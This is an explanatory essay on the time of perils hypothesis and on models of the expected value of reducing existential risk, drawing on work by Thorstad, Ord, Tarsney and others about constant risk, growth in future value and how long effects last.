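# The time of perils hypothesis and the expected value of reducing existential risk

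## What is being valued and how risk is measured

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster just as final, is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. Writers often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations on many worlds discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either limiting its use or perishing. Philosophers and economists are interested in the hypothesis mainly because it affects how much good it does to lower the risk. Getting humanity past a danger this century is worth a great deal if a long future follows, but much less if another danger will probably end humanity's future a few centuries later.

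### Existential catastrophe

The usual name for the disaster is an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks affect everybody and allow no recovery. The bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes many terrible outcomes. For example, Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

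The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks in *The Precipice* as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, but Ord also includes an irreversible collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent and gives several reasons for using a broader concept than extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be *premature* extinction. If equally intelligent and sentient descendants replaced *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a loss. And some outcomes that people survive look about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level.

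Greaves argues that humanity's "potential" should mean the expected value of the future, an average over all the ways things might go, rather than the value of the best possible future. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 99 percent chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1 percent chance of falling. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so under the second definition the takeover destroys no potential, which cannot be right. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's expected value. How large is partly a matter of taste, and Greaves would accept 90 percent or 50 percent. An existential catastrophe is thus human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future value.

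Most models start with extinction alone because it makes the arithmetic easy. Extinction happens once, and the modeller can assign zero value to everything after it, whereas a dystopia would need a value of its own, possibly a negative one. The philosopher David Thorstad also models only extinction in *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority. Thorstad says in a footnote that including other kinds of catastrophe would not make reducing the risk more important. This seems too hasty in at least one case, since preventing a catastrophe that would leave a world worse than an empty one gains more than preventing extinction would.

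### Expected value

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it has a value of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a value of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Carrying the umbrella has the higher expected value, so the walker should take it.

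Suppose the scores were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the advice reverses. The right choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Likewise, anyone who wants to compare a small cut in extinction risk with, say, work against poverty needs some figure for how much better a surviving world would be.

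Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity survives this century and nothing otherwise. With a 20 percent risk of extinction, its expected value is 80. Cutting the risk to 19 percent raises the expected value to 81, so the cut is worth one unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same relation in terms of losses, with expected loss equal to the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. The figure of 100 has to be chosen separately, and models of existential risk usually build it up from the value of one century of human existence at the present level, written *v*.

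### Risk over many centuries

Per-century risk, written *r*, is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a century, given that humanity survives to the start of it. If *r* is 20 percent in every century, the chance that the catastrophe comes in the third century from now is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent, because humanity must first survive two centuries. If humanity reaches the third century, the risk in that century is still 20 percent.

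The chance of surviving two such centuries is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. In general, a constant risk *r* gives a chance of (1 − *r*)^*n* of surviving *n* centuries. Small differences in *r* become enormous ones over time:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 1 in 4.9 billion | about 1 in 10^97 |
| 2% | 81.7% | 13.3% | 1 in 590 million |
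| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Ord notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. For humanity to have even odds of lasting 100 million years (a million centuries) under a constant risk, *r* would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Forecasters often give risk by the year, which can be converted to risk per century by multiplying the yearly chances of survival. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent, so the per-century risk is about 9.5 percent. Adding the annual figures gives 10 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. At 2 percent a year, however, addition gives an impossible 200 percent, while the correct figure is about 87 percent. Conversely, a risk of 20 percent per century is roughly 0.22 percent a year. Comparing two estimates requires converting them to the same time horizon and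 checking that they describe the same event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a single extinction probability can look precise while its horizon and endpoint remain unclear.

None of this requires risk to stay constant. When risk changes over time, modellers use the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) measures hazard by the month because the scenario, a rapid advance in AI that might end in humans losing control, lasts only 18 months at full speed. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative risk, *H*, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. Gan assumes, rather than forecasts, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the full-speed scenario. Survival is then 25 percent, and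 *H* is about 1.39. *H* can exceed one because it is not a probability.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century, 10 percent in the next and 5 percent in the one after. The chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4 percent. In hazard terms, the centuries contribute 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051, which add up to 0.379, and e^(−0.379) gives the same 68.4 percent up to rounding. Adding makes the long run easier to think about. If the hazard rate never drops below some fixed positive level, however low, the total, *H*, grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, *H* levels off and a nonzero chance of surviving indefinitely remains, at least in the mathematics.

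### Two claims and the link between them

Thorstad's article begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have come later. Some of Parfit's followers infer that work to prevent extinction is far more valuable than work on poverty or global health. Thorstad calls their view the astronomical value thesis, which says that the most effective things anyone can now do to lower existential risk have astronomical value. "Astronomical" here means extremely large, but Thorstad sets no cut-off.

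The thesis is about the value of actions to reduce existential risk. The future could be astronomically valuable even if all the available actions to protect it are worth far less, either because they barely change the odds of survival or because their protection does not last long.

Thorstad's article *High Risk, Low Reward* defines existential risk pessimism as the view that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad uses 20 percent for concreteness, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100. In a blog post with the same title, the pessimist instead believes that "per-century levels" of risk are very high, which could easily mean every century. The difference matters most for people who believe in a time of perils, since they can think that risk is 20 percent now and will be tiny a thousand years from now. They are pessimists about this century only. It is safer to keep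 to the article's wording and treat later centuries separately.

Pessimism seems to support the astronomical value thesis, since people generally have more reason to deal with a likely threat than with an unlikely one. A simple calculation appears to support this. Take the future worth 100 units again, and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action gains 2 units if it lowers the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, but only 0.2 units if it lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, so the same proportional cut is worth ten times as much on the pessimist's estimate.

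The sum is correct, but it holds the 100 units fixed while the risk changes. A pessimist who expects the same danger in every later century can't assume this, because the future beyond this century is then likely to be short. Thorstad argues that this effect at least cancels the pessimist's advantage and often outweighs it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the value of the future depends on the level of risk.

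### What the models take for granted

Thorstad wants to persuade people who already accept the astronomical value thesis, so he grants most of their ethical assumptions. His models rank actions by expected value. They give future people equal weight, discounting a far-future century only because humanity may not reach it. He also grants that more good life is better. The standard theory that implies this is totalism, which holds that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it.

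People dispute all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes expected utility theory as the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, but the encyclopedia also has an entry on rival theories, some of which reject it as a standard for how people should choose. On the ethical side, Greaves points out that it is unclear how bad extinction is on person-affecting views, which roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Views that put a very strong priority on reducing suffering are less likely to count extinction as bad, and some writers think early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

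Thorstad holds that objections of this kind would only lower the value of reducing risk further, so granting the assumptions is a concession to the other side. That seems right for the objections just mentioned. It is less clear for people who think extinction would be terrible for reasons other than total welfare, for example because it would leave human projects unfinished. Their concern may not depend much on how many centuries would have followed, and a sum over centuries does not measure it.

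### What an estimate has to specify

With these pieces the value of the future is a sum. Each century contributes its value times the chance that humanity survives to the end of it:

V = *v*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *v*₂(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) + *v*₃(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃) + …

The value of an action is the difference it makes to V. Suppose there are three centuries, each worth *v* if humanity survives it, with a 20 percent risk in each. Then V is (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)*v* = 1.952*v*. An action that halves the risk in the first century only raises V to (0.9 + 0.72 + 0.576)*v* = 2.196*v*. The gain is about a quarter of a century's value, and more than half of it comes from the second and third centuries, which humanity is now more likely to reach. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) represents the same idea with a curve of humanity's value over time. The area under the curve is the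 value of the future, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one.

Using the formula requires choosing a level of risk for the present century, *r*₁, and a path for risk in all later centuries. The path is much harder to choose because it concerns societies and technologies that do not exist yet, and the choice can change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

The estimate must also state how much the action changes those risks and for how long. "A ten percent reduction" might mean a relative reduction, from 20 to 18 percent, or an absolute reduction of ten percentage points, from 20 to 10 percent. Thorstad finds it plausible that an international institution founded now could lower risk for several centuries, but much less plausible that it or its successors would still be doing so millions of years from now.

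Calculating expected value also requires assigning a value to each later century. Later centuries may resemble the present one or have more people with longer and better lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's article describes a race between improvements in the world and accumulating risk, which makes each improvement less likely to happen.

Finally, an estimate that covers more than extinction also has to cover what happens after the catastrophe. Civilization might recover from a collapse after a few centuries, leaving most of the future intact, or survivors might live on for a very long time in a world with little or negative value. Assigning zero value to every such case is a substantive assumption about what the survivors would do.

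## The value of lowering risk when risk stays constant

The simplest assumption about existential risk is that the chance of catastrophe is the same in every century. Hardly anyone believes this, but the calculation can be done by hand, and it shows how much the case for astronomical value depends on other assumptions.

The analysis of constant risk goes back to Toby Ord. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he found that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what would make it truly vast. He later included the model in *The Precipice*. Sittler (2018), whom other writers cite as Thomas Adamczewski, worked through the algebra from an unpublished draft of Ord's and added extensions in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credited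 the model to both and used it to argue against the astronomical value thesis. Thorstad's 2023 article *High risk, low reward* repeats the derivations and names only Ord, whom Thorstad also cites as a defender of the thesis.

### What the future is worth

The model rests on three assumptions. Every century is worth the same amount, *v*. Every century carries the same risk, *r*. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The general sum for the value of the future then becomes

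V = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by (1 − *r*) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves *r*V = *v*(1 − *r*), so

V = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999*v*. Some writers count the present period as already safe and so give *v*/*r* instead, which is always higher by *v*.

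Even a fairly low constant risk makes humanity's expected future short. At 1 percent per century, humanity can expect another 99 centuries, and by Sittler's formula half of that total falls within the first 69 centuries. So unless *r* is tiny, the future at stake is thousands of years long, not billions.

### Lowering risk for one century

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, and the value of the future rises from *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* to *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

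Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, an action that cuts it by a tenth has a 2 percent chance of saving the world, and the saved world is worth 5*v*, counting this century and the four expected after it. If the risk is 2 percent, the same proportional cut has only a 0.2 percent chance of saving the world, but the saved world is worth 50*v*. The expected value is 0.1*v* in both cases. In general, an action that cuts a risk *r* by a fraction *f* saves the world with probability *fr*, and the saved world is worth *v*/*r*, so *r* cancels and the action is worth *fv*.

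The earlier calculation that seemed to favour the pessimist valued the future at 100 units regardless of the risk. Sittler, following Ord, calls this the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by one minus the total risk of never getting there. That total includes every danger on the way to safety, but it is easy to use this century's risk by mistake. The model also assigns no value to partial success, such as surviving a thousand centuries and then dying out.

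Since *f* cannot exceed 1, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most *v*, the value of the century itself, as the Global Priorities Institute notes in its summary of Thorstad's article. Even cutting the risk by 1 percent of its level is worth a year of everybody's life, which few charities could match. But the value shrinks in proportion to *f*. Thorstad considers an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth. If roughly ten billion people live out their lives in a century, that action is worth about a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. On the trivial model, the same action could outweigh everything else if the future at stake is valuable enough.

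### Counting percentage points

Thorstad finds that the pessimist's case becomes even weaker if we compare taking one percentage point off each risk instead of halving it. A pessimist might call this the fairer comparison, on the grounds that cutting risk from 20 to 10 percent is a much bigger achievement than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

Now let *f* be the number of percentage points of risk removed, written as a fraction, so one point is 0.01. The action saves the world with probability *f*, and the saved world is still worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fv*/*r*. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 percent and 0.5*v* if it is 2 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher should value the same absolute cut a hundredth as much. The gain still can't exceed *v*, because *f* can be at most *r*, the whole risk.

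The two measures are easy to mix up, but halving a 1 percent risk adds half a century to humanity's expected duration on either one. Halving the risk removes half a percentage point, and 0.005 divided by 0.01 is 0.5. Sittler first estimates the gain at fifty centuries, then switches to relative cuts, gets half a century, and calls this dramatically lower. The formula gives fifty centuries for removing fifty percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is 1 percent.

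### Lowering risk for longer

So far the action has lowered the risk for only one century. Suppose instead that it brings the risk to zero for *N* centuries, after which the old risk returns. This puts *N* safe centuries in front of the same future as before, so it adds exactly *Nv*, the value of *N* centuries, however high the later risk is.

A permanent relative cut lowers the risk to (1 − *f*)*r* in every century. Putting the new risk into the formula for V and subtracting the old value gives a gain of

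(*f*/(1 − *f*)) × (*v*/*r*).

The gain now grows without limit as *f* approaches 1, and eliminating all risk forever would have infinite value, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. Smaller reductions are worth surprisingly little when the risk is high. At a risk of 20 percent per century, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century is worth 0.56*v*, and lowering it by nine tenths is worth 45*v*.

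| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future with no action | 4*v* | 49*v* | 499*v* |
| Relative cut of a tenth, this century only | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points, this century only | 0.005*v* | 0.05*v* | 0.5*v* |
| No risk for five centuries | 5*v* | 5*v* | 5*v* |
| Relative cut of a tenth, permanently | 0.56*v* | 5.6*v* | 56*v* |

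The actions in different rows don't all take the same resources, so their values shouldn't be compared down a column. Within each row, a higher estimate of risk either leaves the value of the action unchanged or lowers it. This is Thorstad's result about pessimism, and it is correct within the model.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar argument in economics. *The Paradox of Doom* examines how much people discount the future when they face constant risks of both their own death and human extinction. A purely selfish person treats the two risks alike, since either event would end their consumption. A family line treats them differently, because children can replace members who die but cannot protect the line from extinction. If births exactly balance deaths, the family's discount rate equals the extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction,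 the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

Growiec and Prettner's equations treat extinction risk as given, so they directly show only that later benefits count for less. Whether a higher risk also makes lowering that risk less valuable depends on the kind of cut. In the simple model, a relative cut lasting one century is worth the same whatever the starting risk. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that the paradox helps explain why humanity neglects catastrophic risks, but the small size of the effect makes this doubtful. They report that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of around 5 percent a year. An extinction risk of 20 percent per century would add only about 0.22 percentage points to that rate, which lowers the value of a steady, endless stream of benefits by about 4 percent.

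### How long the effects last

Real institutions and treaties fall somewhere between one century and forever. If a relative cut lasts *N* centuries, the same algebra gives a gain of

(*f*/(1 − *f*)) × (*v*/*r*) × [1 − (1 − *r*′)^*N*], where *r*′ = (1 − *f*)*r*.

The part before the square bracket is the value of a permanent cut. The bracket is the chance that humanity dies out within those *N* centuries despite the lower risk. When that chance is high, a temporary cut, such as one from a treaty that later lapses, is worth nearly as much as a permanent one.

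How much persistence matters therefore depends on the level of risk. Suppose again that risk is cut by a tenth. At 20 percent per century, an effect lasting five centuries is worth 0.35*v*, already 63 percent of the value of a permanent one. At 0.2 percent, five centuries give 0.5*v*, less than 1 percent of the permanent value, and the effect must last about 385 centuries to reach half of it. Pessimists therefore have little to gain from building institutions that last for ages, while optimists have a lot to gain if the institutions do last that long, but only then.

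Suppose a treaty cuts existential risk by a tenth for as long as it is in force. If risk is 2 or 0.2 percent per century, the treaty has to last about a thousand years to be worth one century of human existence. At 20 percent, it can never be worth that much. A value of a thousand centuries, which is still short of what most people mean by astronomical, is impossible at all three levels of risk in the table. It is possible at 0.01 percent per century, but the treaty would have to last about 2.6 million years. Thorstad's doubts that institutions could survive that long seem hard to dispute.

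Ord's model assumes that a reduction in risk lasts one century, and Thorstad briefly discusses longer and permanent effects. Later modellers have treated the duration as a variable. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measures time in years and gives each action a persistence *P*, the number of years before the risk returns to its old level. For example, a law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

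Muñoz Morán then calculates the value of cutting risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. With constant risk and constant value, the cut is worth 0.0001 years of present human existence if it lasts one year, 0.0047 if it lasts 50, 0.030 if it lasts 500 and 0.044 if it lasts 2,000. The formula above gives the same figures for an annual risk of 0.223 percent (20 percent per century), and it gives 0.045 for a permanent cut. Extending the cut from one year to 50 therefore multiplies its value by 47, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises it by less than half.

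These calculations assume that the action works at full strength and then stops abruptly, but most real effects probably fade. If an action's effect keeps a share *d* of its strength from each century to the next, a small cut of *f* is worth *fv* in the first century. Each later century adds *d*(1 − *r*) times as much as the one before, because the effect is weaker and humanity may not be there to benefit. The total is *fv*/(1 − *d*(1 − *r*)). If the effect halves every century, the total is 1.7*fv* at a risk of 20 percent and just under 2*fv* at 0.2 percent. An action that fades this quickly is worth at most twice as much as one that works for a single century, however safe the future is. If the effect loses only 1 percent of its strength per century, the total is 4.8*fv* at the higher risk and 83*fv* at the lower.

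Fading and extinction enter this formula in the same way, so a lower estimate of future risk makes long-term effects valuable only if those effects are also durable.

There is little evidence on how long the effects of reducing risk last. Muñoz Morán suspects that they rarely last more than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken them and because somebody else would probably have done something similar soon anyway. Muñoz Morán gives arguments for this hypothesis but no data. Suppose an action lowers risk for ten years, but without it another group would have taken the same action in the fifth year. Counting all ten years then overstates what the first group achieved, and Muñoz Morán leaves open how to correct for this.

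Ord is more hopeful. In the draft that Sittler quotes, Ord suggests that lessons from controlling nuclear arms might apply to other dangers, and that stable institutions for handling new risks could be useful throughout the future. Work on the idea of existential risk might also help later generations set priorities. More recently, Ord has pointed out that if society could settle into any of several long-term equilibria, early actions might change which one it reaches. Nobody would have to maintain this effect for a million years, but it depends on society reaching an equilibrium, and in that case the assumption of constant risk probably no longer holds.

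### Which measure to use

Someone who has settled on a level of risk for this century will rank projects to reduce it the same way whether they measure the reductions in percentage points or as fractions of that risk. Removing two percentage points from a 20 percent risk is the same as removing a tenth of it. The saved world is worth the same whichever project saves it, so the best project is the one that removes the most percentage points per dollar.

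Absolute cuts in risk are convenient because they put different dangers on one scale. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, a question on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), asks how much it would be worth paying to remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. Suppose the answer is X dollars. On Ord's estimates, asteroids pose a risk of about one in a million this century, so removing all of it is worth a hundredth of X. Climate change poses a risk of about one in a thousand, so reducing it is worth at most 10X. These ratios hold whatever X is, but X depends on how long the future is likely to be. A price set by somebody who expects later centuries to be safe is therefore far too high for somebody who expects constant danger.

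The absolute and relative measures give different results when people revise their estimate of the risk, or when two people with different estimates compare their conclusions. The outcome then depends on how much risk the same effort would remove at each level of risk. Using an absolute cut assumes that each percentage point costs the same to remove, whether it is the first of twenty or the last of two. Using a relative cut assumes that halving a large risk costs as much as halving a small one, which would be true if every extra million dollars removed the same proportion of the remaining risk.

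Ord and Sittler defend the relative measure because points of risk become harder to remove as fewer remain. This seems right for most safety work, since people usually fix the easy problems first. It also explains why Ord found "no sweet spot" between high and low risk. When risk is high, there is little future to save, and when it is low, there is little risk left to remove. Ord adds that it is not strange for halving the risk to be worth half a century of civilization, since people might have to give up new technologies or accept much more surveillance to achieve it.

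The absolute measure fits better when an action addresses a danger whose size does not depend on other risks. A telescope that finds every large asteroid lowers risk by the same few millionths whether or not engineered diseases turn out to be worse than expected. The telescope is worth less to someone who thinks other risks are high, because on that view something else will probably destroy the world.

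Pessimists have a better reply than switching measures. In an interview that *The value of x-risk reduction* discusses, Ord argued that a high risk is probably a neglected one, so an extra unit of work achieves more. If so, *f* is larger when *r* is larger, and since the gain is *fv*, pessimism does raise the value of the work, even in the simple model. The post replies that this requires two conditions. First, people must be able to supply the neglected input, since more researchers will not help much if the real shortage is political support. Second, returns must diminish, because if nothing works until research passes some threshold, the first efforts in a neglected field may achieve almost nothing.

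The post illustrates the opposite case with a made-up formula in which labour and capital together determine the yearly risk. Doubling the labour when the risk is about 31 percent raises the value of the future from 3.24 years to 4.17. Doubling the capital in a much safer world raises it from 1,268 years to more than 255,000. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because under the formula the extra capital removes over 99 percent of the remaining risk, the extra labour removes about a fifth, and both changes are permanent. The formula therefore assumes increasing returns at low risk, which Ord and Sittler think unlikely.

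The effect of greater pessimism also depends on which danger it concerns. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, with 4 points coming from engineered diseases and 16 from everything else. A programme that halves the disease risk this century removes 2 points and is worth 0.02 × *v*/0.20, or 0.1*v*. If the disease risk is instead 8 points per century, the total is 24 percent, and the programme removes 4 points and is worth 0.17*v*. If the extra 4 points come from other dangers, the programme still removes only 2 points and is worth 0.08*v*. In general, halving one danger for this century is worth half of that danger's share of the total risk, times *v*. Someone who becomes more worried about engineered diseases in particular therefore has good reason to work on them, even if they expect the risk never to fall.

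## How growth in future value and population changes the result

In the constant-value model, a century in which people have settled thousands of worlds is worth no more than the present one. People who think the future is astronomically valuable usually expect later centuries to have far more people, or people with much better lives. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is smallest for those who think the risk is high.

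Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of reaching the end of any century in the same proportion. Whatever path value takes, the gain is therefore a fixed share of V, the value of the future without the cut:

V × *fr*/(1 − *r*).

### Linear, quadratic and cubic growth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tries three paths on which the *N*th century from now is worth *N*, *N*² or *N*³ times *v*. The gains are:

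- linear growth: *fv*/*r*
- quadratic growth: *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*²
- cubic growth: *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³

For a relative cut of a tenth, this century only, they come to:

| Path of value | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
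| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Raising the estimated risk from 0.2 to 20 percent divides the value of the risk reduction by 100 under linear growth, about 11,000 under quadratic growth, and about 1.2 million under cubic growth.

Pessimism about risk lowers expected value more when growth is faster, because faster growth puts more of the value in later centuries, which a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach. Under cubic growth with a 20 percent risk per century, the 13th and 14th centuries from now add the most to the total, and each is worth over 2,000*v*. With a 0.02 percent risk, the largest contribution comes from around the 15,000th century, which is worth more than three trillion *v*. In both cases, humanity has roughly a 5 percent chance of getting that far.

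### Expansion through space

Cubic growth would occur if settlers spread out from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, because the volume they occupy would grow with the cube of time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low guess. Tarsney assumes that settlers set out after those thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star they reach supports 300 million people. He also assumes a single constant yearly rate for all events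 that would erase the difference the research made, such as a later catastrophe or the rise of another civilization in humanity's place.

If humanity settles space, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as that rate is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3 percent a century. If humanity instead stays in the solar system at its present level of value, the rate has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or a little over one in a million per century. Space settlement lets the research do more good at a much higher rate of risk, but someone who expects a constant risk of 20 percent per century would still choose the health programmes on these numbers.

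In part of Tarsney's results, a tenfold fall in the rate makes the research ten thousand times more valuable. This relation is steeper than Thorstad's because Tarsney fixes the cut in risk in percentage points, which adds one more power of *r*. The steep rise doesn't continue, because the settlers have filled the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and stars are much sparser beyond it. Thorstad's figure of 75 billion *v* depends on cubic growth lasting longer than 1.3 million years.

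The date when growth begins matters much more if risk is high than if it is low. When Tarsney postpones settlement by 500 years, the threshold falls only from 0.000135 to 0.000133. But if risk is 20 percent per century and value stays at *v* for ten centuries before cubic growth begins, the one-tenth cut in risk is worth 6.6*v*, compared with 60.5*v* without the delay. If growth begins after fifty centuries, the cut is worth 0.1*v*, about the same as with no growth. At a risk of 0.02 percent per century, the fifty-century delay reduces the cut's value by only about 1 percent.

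Thorstad also doubts that a spacefaring population would keep setting sail in every direction for many centuries, and this seems a fair doubt. Tarsney's model requires people to want the extra room as well as to have the means of reaching it. (Whether settlement would also make humanity safer is a separate question.)

### Plateaus and exponential growth

Growth may stop much sooner if people stay near the Sun or run short of energy, land or materials. If no century is ever worth more than *M* times the present one, cutting one century's risk by a fraction *f* can't be worth more than *fMv*, however low the risk. Suppose value grows linearly until a century is worth 100*v* and then stays there. Cutting one century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5*v* if the risk per century is 20 percent, 4.3*v* at 2 percent, 9.1*v* at 0.2 percent and 9.9*v* at 0.02 percent. A higher risk still makes the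 cut worth less, but once the risk is low enough for humanity to last long into the plateau, assuming an even lower risk adds little to the cut's value.

Exponential growth behaves quite differently. If value multiplies by *a* every century, the cut is worth

*frav*/(1 − *a*(1 − *r*)),

provided that *a*(1 − *r*) is below one. At a risk of 20 percent and growth of 20 percent per century, a cut of a tenth is worth 0.6*v*. If growth reaches 25 percent per century, the future has infinite expected value. Thorstad's text calls these growth rates annual, but the formula applies them per century, and 25 percent per century is only about 0.22 percent a year. Economies have often grown much faster than that. At 2.1 percent a year, output grows eightfold in a century, and if value did the same forever, the total would be infinite even with an 80 percent risk in every century.

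If value grew exponentially forever, estimates of risk would be irrelevant, but there are good reasons to reject that assumption. Thorstad calculates that world income per person, growing at 2.1 percent a year from $12,000, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Space settlers can't travel faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of time, and their resources can't grow exponentially for long. A person with a million times more money also isn't a million times better off. Tarsney points out that economists usually assume welfare rises more slowly than consumption, and often that it has an upper limit.

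Other modellers have therefore looked at growth that slows down. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, the short version of Muñoz Morán's report, includes cubic growth and logistic growth, which follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 combinations of risk and growth that the paper covers.

### Fewer people, or vastly more

A larger territory produces a larger population only if people have enough children to fill it, and birth rates are currently falling. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. A newer forecast by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, reported by IntelliNews in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate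 for the first time*, puts the peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) estimates how many people would be born if the whole world settled at the recent American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. Fewer than 30 billion people would be born after today. About 120 billion have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all humans would already have been born, even without a catastrophe. The paper responds to a picture in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which draws one stick figure for every ten billion future people. Ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years would need five million figures, while the low-fertility future would need at most three.

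The exact fertility rate hardly matters as long as it stays well below two. At 1.8 children per woman, 23 percent of all human births are still to come, and at 1.0 the share is 14 percent. Geruso and Spears don't offer this as a forecast, and they think it silly to extend the curve down to the last couple. But they cite a projection that gives a 90 percent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and they know of no population that has recovered from low fertility to a lasting rate above replacement. The later version of their chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, argues that no natural force pushes fertility back towards two.

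A shrinking population changes both the size of the numbers and Thorstad's result about pessimism. In the scenario with 1.66 children per woman, births fall from 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million in 2350, which is close to halving every century. With *a* = 0.5 in the exponential formula, cutting risk by a tenth is worth 0.017*v* if the risk is 20 percent and 0.002*v* if it is 2 percent, so the pessimist now has the stronger reason to act. Later catastrophes would destroy little when humanity is dwindling anyway, so the size of the present danger matters most. With exponential paths, a higher risk makes a relative cut more valuable if *a* is below one and less valuable if *a* is above one. Thorstad uses the demographic forecasts as a reason to doubt cubic growth. A permanent decline would also restore the link between high risk and high priority, though the values would be far too small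 to be astronomical.

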